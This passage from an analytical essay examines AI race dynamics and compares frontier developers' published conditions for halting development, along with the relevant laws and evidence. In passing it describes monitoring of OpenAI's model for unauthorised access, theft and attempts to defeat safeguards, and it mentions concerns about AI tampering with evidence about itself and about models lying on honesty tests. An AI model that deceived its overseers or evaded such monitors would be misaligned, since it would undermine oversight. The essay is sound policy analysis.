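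At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, both men already had the right preferences, but each lacked a way to see, and trust, that the other had stopped.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes conditions in which companies would keep racing even if the danger became great. If the winner takes nearly everything and everybody suffers the catastrophe whoever causes it, a company that holds back gives up the prize and still bears the risk. In this model, greater danger even widens the range of situations in which racing is rational. The result depends heavily on the winner taking nearly everything, and it isn't obvious that this is true of AI companies, since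 several now sell competing models.

A little evidence comes from people playing a simple version of an AI race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and paid more, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. Increasing the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option.

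In a further analysis of 338 participants, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but this effect was weaker than the paper's title suggests and was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these comparisons in advance. The experiment gives us less reason to assume that danger will frighten competitors into stopping, but each player's risk fell on that player alone, so it doesn't show how a company would weigh a catastrophe that hurt everyone.

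### Investors who ride a bubble

In financial markets, too, well-informed people knowingly stay too long. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) models a market in which asset prices grow faster than a safe investment and, at some random date, rise above what the assets are worth. Rational investors discover this one after another, without knowing whether they found out earlier or later than the others. The bubble bursts when enough of them have sold, or at a final date if too few ever do.

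Each investor in a bubble wants to sell just before the crash. Let *g* be the growth rate of the price, *r* the safe rate of return, and β the fraction of the price that a crash would wipe out. Staying in the market pays as long as the chance of a crash in the next period is below (*g* − *r*)/β. If the price grows one percentage point a month faster than a safe investment, and a crash would wipe out 25% of it, an investor stays until the monthly chance of a crash reaches 4%.

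So everyone keeps the asset for a while after learning that it is overpriced. If investors find out at times that are far enough apart, they never burst the bubble, and it grows to its maximum size even though they all know about it and could end it together. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's Quantum Fund, knew in 2000 that technology stocks were overvalued but held on to them. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said, and he resigned as his losses mounted. The Tiger fund had refused to buy those stocks, and it closed because its returns fell behind those of funds that bought them.

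A frontier developer may be in a similar position if it can see danger ahead, thinks there is still time, and expects to lose staff and investors by leaving first. In the model, a public event can trigger a wave of selling even if it contains no new information, because all the investors see it at once. But if too few of them sell, the others learn that the bubble is stronger than they feared, and those who sold buy back in. An AI incident that everyone noticed might likewise start a general pause, and a pause that soon collapsed might leave the race stronger than before.

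The comparison fails in one important way. An investor who sells in time escapes the crash, but a developer that leaves the race can still be harmed by a catastrophe that a competitor's model causes, so it lacks the investor's selfish reason to get out before everyone else. The investor's rule also counts only the investor's own losses, so a developer that used it would ignore almost everyone a catastrophe would hurt.

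The developers have another advantage over the investors in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model. Those investors are glad that they can't coordinate, because it lets them keep profiting at the expense of less sophisticated traders. Hassabis and Amodei say they would prefer to stop together, and companies can announce a pause or ask for a law, which would make no sense for a trader hoping to sell first.

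### One more step

A developer with no competitors could still go too far by taking steps that each seem reasonable. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), by the philosopher Warren Quinn, describes how this can happen. Quinn imagines a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never move back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week the money looks worth taking. Yet at setting 1,000 he would be in such pain that he would gladly give up his $10 million to return to 0.

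Developers also improve their models in small steps. Suppose the fourth generation in the worked example arrived as forty updates, each carrying a risk of about 0.2%. Probably no test could distinguish that risk from zero, and every update would bring in money or useful results. The reasoning that justified the first update would justify each of the others, but together the forty would carry the full 8% risk.

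One reply is that some of the steps must be worse than they look. If the whole series does more harm than good, then so does the average step, and the man is wrong to treat a difference he can't feel as no difference. Defenders of orthodox decision theory have to say something like this, as White (2015) points out in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, and so they have to deny that there is a real puzzle. For AI the reply seems right, because a 0.2% chance of catastrophe is very bad whether or not anybody can measure it. But knowing that some updates aren't worth the risk doesn't help a developer that can't tell which ones.

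The standard solution is to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. The man might pick setting 300, more or less at random from an acceptable range, and stop there even though 301 looks slightly better when he gets there. Quinn thought that a reasonable plan stays binding as long as it correctly anticipated the facts. The philosopher Michael Bratman appeals to regret, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007). If the man changes his plan once merely because he would like to go one setting higher, he will have the same reason to change it again, and will end up at a setting he regrets.

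Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, doubt that the plan matters so much. If the self-torturer plans to stop at setting 25 but stops at 26, it is hard to say what he has done wrong. On their view, no single step has to be a mistake, and he only needs to stop soon enough. This is reasonable when one more step does little harm, but much less so when the next generation of models would raise the total risk from 2.6% to 10.4%.

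White has a different objection, that the standard solution can't explain what is wrong with a man who never made a plan and went all the way to 1,000. He proposes judging the man by the plan it would have been reasonable to make, whether or not he made it. By that standard, a developer couldn't excuse itself by saying it had never promised to stop.

In Quinn's story the man can try all the settings each week before returning to his own, so he knows roughly where the pain becomes unbearable. A developer can't try a catastrophe and then go back, which makes a stopping point harder to choose but also more useful. *Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency on the Value of the Precautionary Principle* reaches a related conclusion in economics. If a decision-maker would know immediately that it had passed a tipping point, a fixed cap on its actions adds nothing. If it wouldn't know, it may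 later be tempted to depart from its own best plan, and a cap it can't adjust for a set period may help.

Even in theory, such limits have a weakness. Quinn's account allows people to revise a plan when they learn something it didn't anticipate, and a developer learns something new from every model it trains. If the developer hasn't decided beforehand what evidence would justify going past the stopping point, it will probably find a reason to continue when it gets there.

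## What do the published policies say would make a company stop?

A developer deciding in advance when to stop would put the rule in its safety framework. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three frameworks, all of which set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. Since then, Anthropic has made its duty to halt depend on what its competitors do, and OpenAI has begun to rewrite its framework.

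The table compares five developers. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published the versions shown here in 2025 and may have revised them since.

| Developer and version | Trigger | What must stop | Who decides | What lets work resume | Escape clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A model that can automate AI research, if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its close competitors are demonstrably careful | Development and deployment, "as needed" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or safety that matches careful competitors' | The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
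| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Further development | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Safeguards that OpenAI has specified for this level and considers sufficient | OpenAI may require less if a competitor has a similar model without similar safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A critical capability level without an adequate safety case | Release, and some large-scale internal use | Internal councils | An approved safety case | Some measures are recommendations whose value depends on other developers adopting them |
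| Meta, February 2025 | A model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack, with a risk that Meta can't mitigate | Development | Senior leadership | Measures that bring the risk down | The word "uniquely" excludes dangers that other tools already create |
| xAI, August 2025 | Poor scores on set tests, or an imminent threat | Release after poor scores; possibly a running system after a threat | xAI | Better scores, or a more targeted response to the threat | Shutting down a system is optional |

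### Anthropic's duty to wait while it is ahead

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its plans whatever anyone else does. It hopes to promote the recommendations by example and by lobbying for them, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

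Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to adequate safeguards regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

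The separation between Anthropic's own plans and its industry-wide recommendations matters more for some dangers than for others. The two are almost the same for models that could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic expects to meet its recommendations for these models, and it plans to keep its existing protections, which include filters on what the model will answer, or replace them with stronger ones.

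Anthropic's recommendations for all developers and its own plan are much further apart for AI that can automate research. It recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that nobody could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe, even with the backing of a leading state. The argument should also cover malicious employees, including the chief executive, and the possibility that the AI has tampered with the evidence about itself. Anthropic's own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models' alignment, improve its search for ways around its safeguards, and publish risk reports with outside review. The company could do all of this and still be unable to make the argument it recommends. It acknowledges this, saying it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced.

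Anthropic considers a model "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, which can happen in two ways. The company's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. Or AI progress could become twice as fast, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and seem likely to accelerate further.

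"Twice as fast" means making two years' progress in one year. If better algorithms and more computing power normally gave a ninefold improvement each year, doubling the pace would give an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Anthropic compares the new rate with both the rate it would have expected and the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to research.

In July Anthropic clarified that the second test is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools have made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. The company wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress may continue without speeding up. But this also means that AI could do a very large share of the research without meeting the test, as long as other things were slowing the field down.

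The duty to delay is in Appendix A, which sets out three scenarios. The fourth row of this table covers everything else.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
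| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall safety | Yes, until it does |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
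| Anything else, including a close race with a careless competitor | To "strongly consider" pausing if this would make its models safer | No |

In the first scenario, Anthropic's duty to delay lasts only as long as its lead. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead when it builds a highly capable model, and it regards a lead of less than three months as insignificant. If the argument for safety takes four months to put together, Anthropic must wait until it is done. If it takes nine, the duty lapses after about five, because competitors will have narrowed the lead to three months. Anthropic could then go ahead with four months of work on the safety argument still to do.

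These numbers are invented because Anthropic doesn't say how long a significant lead is. The duty begins only if there is "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, but it ends when Anthropic no longer *believes* that it has a significant lead. A rumour about a competitor's model could easily be enough to end the duty, even though it might not meet the standard of evidence for starting it.

There is a reasonable case for a limit of this kind. Once a careless competitor has caught up, waiting prevents only the danger from Anthropic's own model. Similarly, in the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows. But a company that plans to use its lead for safety must be ahead when the danger comes, which gives it a reason to go faster now.

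The second scenario encourages competitors to show that they are careful, since Anthropic promises to be at least as careful. If two companies each adopted this rule and could see each other's safety work, neither would gain much by being less careful. The weakness is that the duty applies only if *all* the competitors at this level can make a strong argument. If three companies could and a fourth could not, Anthropic would have no duty under this scenario to match the three.

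Appendix A requires no delay in a close race with at least one careless company, which is probably the most dangerous case. Its two duties to delay also don't apply to a model that could help design new biological weapons but could not automate AI research. Anthropic promises to address that danger by extending its existing protections to more uses, identifying the most worrying threats and advising policymakers. It recommends, but does not promise, security at roughly the fourth of the think tank RAND's five levels, a level meant to withstand most attacks by leading state hackers.

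In an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers that appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. This matters for employees who might want to argue for a pause, but it isn't a commitment that outsiders can hold the company to.

### How Anthropic could continue when the risk is high

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development or release can go ahead. They then send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees set up to protect the company's public mission.

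The process is stricter if marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to continue. The board and the trust must then explicitly approve the risk report. The report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total.

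Anthropic deserves credit for having to say all this in public. But the rule is a procedure for carrying on when the risk is high, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise that "we would stop" if the company came to believe AI could not be built safely. The policy allows Anthropic to keep that promise by pausing, but doesn't require it to.

Outside reviewers can comment on Anthropic's risk reports but cannot veto its decisions. Anthropic must commission a full external review if a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished before the board considers the report, but the comments may be published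 after the company has made its decision. A separate annual review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

Anthropic can also change the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new version, with a list of changes, no later than the day it takes effect. Outsiders would therefore be able to see that a condition had been weakened, but they might get no advance notice.

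### OpenAI's halt at "Critical"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds in each of three areas. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat.

| Area | High | Critical |
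|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat | The model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | The model automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
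| AI self-improvement | The model is as useful as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

When a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must have suitable security while developing it and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing it. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if it never intends to release the model. It must "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard.

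OpenAI's condition for stopping is clearer than Anthropic's in one important way, because the duty to halt does not depend on who is ahead. OpenAI's framework covers three kinds of danger, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay applies only at the threshold for automated research. Fortune described OpenAI's clause as a commitment to pause once a model reached the Critical level, to give the company time to work out further protections.

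It is less clear when the halt ends. Read literally, the framework lets OpenAI end it by writing down which safeguards a Critical model needs. But the framework also requires the safeguards to sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so the more sensible reading is that OpenAI has to write a standard and then meet it. OpenAI itself writes the standard and decides whether it has met it. If it had already written and met the standard before a model reached Critical, it would not need to halt. OpenAI can also release a model that reaches Critical. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, with stronger protections.

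*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published when the framework came out in April 2025, complained that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. It also argued that "sufficiently minimize" explains very little, since anybody would want to sufficiently minimise the risk at any level of danger. The High threshold for biology is also vague, because OpenAI doesn't specify whether a model must be able to help nearly all novices make a weapon or only one in ten thousand. Two careful testers could therefore disagree about whether a model had reached it.

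Anthropic and OpenAI set different thresholds for self-improvement. A threefold acceleration in AI progress could meet Anthropic's test of doubled progress but would not meet OpenAI's test of a fivefold speed-up, though the comparison is rough because the baselines differ. OpenAI's example of a fivefold speed-up is a new generation of models in four weeks, and the speed-up must last for several months. By the time this test was met, OpenAI could have built three or more new generations, and stopping even one generation late can be very harmful if the risk is rising steeply. OpenAI acknowledges that this is a lagging indicator. Its alternative test, a superhuman research scientist, is meant to give an earlier warning, but somebody has to decide what counts as superhuman.

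OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a committee of the board. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and makes recommendations, which the leadership can accept or reject. The group must try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That instruction is sensible for routine safeguards but odd for a group that may need to recommend a halt.

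### Safeguards during development

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It had not yet published an update on 7 August 2026, when it determined that Astra might already have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the protections the company was adding, some of which were already in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

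OpenAI wants safeguards against someone using such a model to attack well-defended systems, and against the model attacking them without being asked. The second danger exists even before release, so OpenAI's strict security for work involving Astra includes stronger isolation of the programs the model writes and tighter limits on their internet access.

It also requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and pass anything worrying to slower, more powerful AI investigators. These check the model's actions and any reasoning they can see for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

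If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This may be the best-specified exit condition either company has published. It defines the trigger, the people responsible and the deadline, makes pausing the default if the teams are unsure, and doesn't depend on what competitors are doing.

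The rule stops only the activity in question, which could be as small as a single test. But a developer could apply the same design to a whole training run. If its safety team could not establish within, say, a month that a model was below a dangerous threshold, training would stop until the team could. Neither Anthropic's Appendix A nor OpenAI's halt clause has such a deadline.

### If a competitor takes fewer precautions

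If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards, its escape clause lets it adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support its claim that they are.

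OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's in one useful respect, because it applies only if a competitor has built the dangerous system. Anthropic's duty in the first scenario can end because Anthropic believes a competitor is catching up. But OpenAI doesn't explain how its clause affects the halt at Critical. If OpenAI required weaker safeguards, it could presumably meet those requirements and resume work sooner.

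The April 2025 critique supports including the clause, partly because the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. But it expresses doubt that OpenAI would keep its promise to remain more protective than its competitor. Outsiders could check that promise only if both companies published enough about their safeguards, and the careless company would have little reason to do so.

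Competitors' conduct can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the escape clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for a release, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. A competitor's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look more adequate in an ordinary assessment. OpenAI's policy requires a public admission when the company makes adjustments under the escape clause, but doesn't mention that requirement in its list of what the group considers.

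### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The company said it needed an approach that built on the framework but went further, covering both training and deployment.

The most important proposal, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, was published on 28 September. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify these practices.

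Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI continues development unless it finds that a model has reached the Critical capability level. If it had to make a safety case first, a missing or unconvincing case would be enough to stop the run, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. Such a rule would be only as strict as the people who judged the case, and OpenAI has not yet shown that it would let outsiders judge it.

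On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from research through internal use to public release. It appears not to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by early December. OpenAI has announced stricter practices, but as far as outsiders can tell, its written condition for stopping is still the one from April 2025.

### The promise to help a competitor

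OpenAI made a very different promise in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It made the promise because it worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. The details would be agreed case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

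Unlike the other conditions for stopping, which depend on danger, this one depends on someone else's success. It fits OpenAI's stated mission, which under the Charter is fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others build AGI that benefits everyone. It would also partly address the problem of racing, because a company that joins its closest competitor removes that competitor's main reason to hurry, though other competitors may remain.

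The Charter is unusually specific in giving a probability and a time period, but OpenAI could still easily avoid acting on the commitment. It could say that the other project was not value-aligned, that the project's chance of success was only 40%, or that OpenAI itself was closer to AGI. The Charter also says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge" to be effective, and a company that takes this seriously will tend to believe that it is ahead.

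It is unclear whether the promise still stands. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June 2026, but two months earlier the company had published new principles. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) pointed out that these do not mention stepping aside for another project. In *Our principles*, OpenAI instead expects periods when it will have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". This would at least be a response to danger, and it could involve a pause. But collaborating with a competitor is much less than ceasing to compete with it, and OpenAI does not specify what would trigger the collaboration.

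In practice OpenAI competes hard with Anthropic, which also says that safety is central to its mission. The 2018 promise would be more credible if OpenAI said which projects it considered value-aligned and how close it thought they were to building AGI.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is mainly about mitigation. It defines critical capability levels for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research, and uses tests meant to give early warning that a model is approaching one. If a model reaches one of these levels, the company prepares a safety case before releasing it and, for some capabilities, before using it internally on a large scale.

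Under Google DeepMind's policy, as quoted in the 2025 comparison *All the lab's AI safety plans*, one or more internal bodies, such as the AGI Safety Council, review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. The plan could include a halt, but the policy does not require one. Similarly, Hassabis has publicly proposed a coordinated slowdown but has not promised that his company would stop alone.

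In its February 2025 framework, Meta promises more directly to stop. If a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has identified, and the risk can't be mitigated, Meta says it will stop development and restrict access to a small number of experts. If the model would make such a scenario significantly easier to carry out without uniquely enabling it, Meta says it won't release the model but may continue to work on it.

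Meta's condition for stopping is met only if its model would "uniquely" enable an attack. If a competitor's model could already provide the same help, the condition would not be met. Under such a rule, the last company to reach a dangerous level might never have to stop. Meta considers marginal risk when it decides whether a threshold applies, so it needs no separate escape clause.

xAI's August 2025 framework has the most precise numbers. Before release, a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests about dangerous biology and chemistry, and should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. Outsiders with access to the model and the tests could check both figures. But the first figure shows how often the model refuses to help and not how dangerous it would be if somebody got around its refusals, and a model that lied 45% of the time would pass the honesty test. If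 xAI learned of an imminent threat, such as a loss of control, it might temporarily shut down the system involved. It does not promise to stop training at any level of capability.

### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered how each company identifies, analyses, evaluates and reduces risks, and who is responsible for doing so. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

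Four companies scored 50% on policies to halt development, the highest score, and the other eight scored 25% or less. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52% overall, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low marks. The scores are judgments about documents, and a company with a vague policy might still behave well in an emergency. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026, so we can learn little about Appendix A from Anthropic's score.

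### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces catastrophic risks and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. The company sets its own thresholds and chooses what to do when a model reaches them. The law does not require the company to name any circumstance in which it would stop.

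A company that promises a halt in its legal framework can face a civil penalty for breaking that promise. The penalty makes the promise more credible, but it also gives companies a reason not to make one. Companies may also revise their frameworks if they publish significant changes, and the reasons for them, within 30 days.

OpenAI now has two frameworks, the voluntary Preparedness Framework and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to comply with SB 53. When it introduced the second in May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and its highest level for cyberattacks is almost identical to the Preparedness Framework's Critical level. But it doesn't include the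 Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt further development. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI promises not to deploy the model until it has added enough protection. Its strongest promise about development is therefore in the voluntary document, where it is probably harder for California to enforce.

New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The ban covered only release, so a company could have kept training a model it was not allowed to release.

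The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring an exit condition. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are too high, or soon will be, the company must reduce them before it continues. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only this chapter. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

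Signatories also have to say in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI says in its legal framework that it allows a margin for error, and that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. But the code lets each company set its own level of acceptable risk, subject to scrutiny by the EU's AI Office. One company could therefore have to stop while another with an equally dangerous model carried on.

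## Can a developer tell in time that the danger has arrived?

All these conditions for stopping depend on somebody judging how dangerous a model is. Developers rely on capability tests, comparisons with people and the opinions of their own staff, and each of these can mislead them.

### How developers judge a model

In a capability test, a developer sets a model tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, such as breaking into a computer system. A high score shows that the model can do those tasks, but a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring out its full ability. When Anthropic reviewed its tests in 2024, it found that some lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason in written steps or make several attempts and keep the best. It still thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models by much.

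Tests also become less useful as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that the company's models have reached the top of its best task-based tests of AI research. Once that happens, a test can no longer distinguish a model that has just mastered the tasks from one that could do far more.

A developer can also run a trial to find out whether people do better with a model than without it. This is closer to what the developer wants to know, but a trial can take months, and by then there may be a newer model. Asking employees is quicker. They know better than anyone how much of their work the model can do, but their finances and careers may depend on the answer.

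The evidence is rarely conclusive, so the developer's decision depends heavily on what it has to prove. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. It will carry on if it acts only when it can show that the model is dangerous, but it will add safeguards or stop if it must show that the model is safe. In October 2024 Anthropic chose the stricter rule. It stopped relying on tests specified in advance and required "an affirmative case" that its models were far enough below each threshold.

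### The grey zone

In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against biological weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of its policy, wrote more than nine months later that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a lot of effort and a well-funded randomised trial. He calls this the grey zone, where a developer can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high.

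Karnofsky said the trial's results were still to come. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) fits his description and may be the trial he meant. It randomly assigned novices to work with AI models or with only the internet, and tested whether they could complete the core steps of making a virus from genetic material: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it.

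This result offers little reassurance, because so few people succeeded in either group that it is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. A trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6% to 12%. Some results also suggested that AI helped. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, and among people who stayed for the whole study, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the others. Because the study compared several tasks, a difference like this on one of them could easily be due to chance.

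Results from computer-based tests are much more alarming. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and did coding tasks. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and with it they often scored close to or above experts. The exception was a long virology task, where everyone received the key scientific paper and AI made no clear difference.

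The two studies can both be right, because AI may help people much more with knowing what to do in a laboratory than with doing it. But a developer that relied on the computer tasks would worry a lot more than one that relied on the laboratory trial. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones were already in use when the results came out.

Karnofsky concluded that it had been a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious risk, but late enough that a campaign for worldwide action could realistically succeed. He expects that developers will become unable to show that risk is low long before they can convince others that it is high.

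A developer can act without knowing whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic added safeguards in May 2025 without proof of danger, and OpenAI tightened its security in August 2026 because Astra might have critical cyber capability. But both companies could keep developing models while taking these precautions. A long halt is much harder to justify to investors, staff and governments when the reason is that nobody can rule out a disaster.

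### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's duty to delay depends on its threshold for AI that automates AI research, and the company has rewritten that threshold repeatedly. The table uses the wording in Anthropic's policy and list of changes, and Williams and Freund's account of the older versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

| Version | What would meet the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development |
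| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower threshold: a model that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works only remotely. Higher threshold: a model that can dramatically speed up the combined gains from computing power and better algorithms |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | A doubling of the pace of overall AI progress, and not merely of researchers' productivity |
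| 3.4, July 2026 | Models that can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI and seems likely to lead to further acceleration |

If a model crossed the lower threshold in version 2.1, which was meant to come first, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. But it admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a sabotage risk report on the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

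Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold. The timing looks bad, because Anthropic dropped the test just as it was becoming hard to pass. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, so the trouble with Opus 4.6 can't have been the original reason for it. Either way, the company lost the earlier of its two warnings.

The burden of proof also changed. The 2024 rule required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, so unclear evidence called for caution. Under version 3.4, the threshold for automated research is met only if Anthropic determines that it has been, so the company can continue when the evidence is unclear. The new rule is less demanding about the cause of any acceleration, though, since it only has to be plausible that AI is responsible for much of it.

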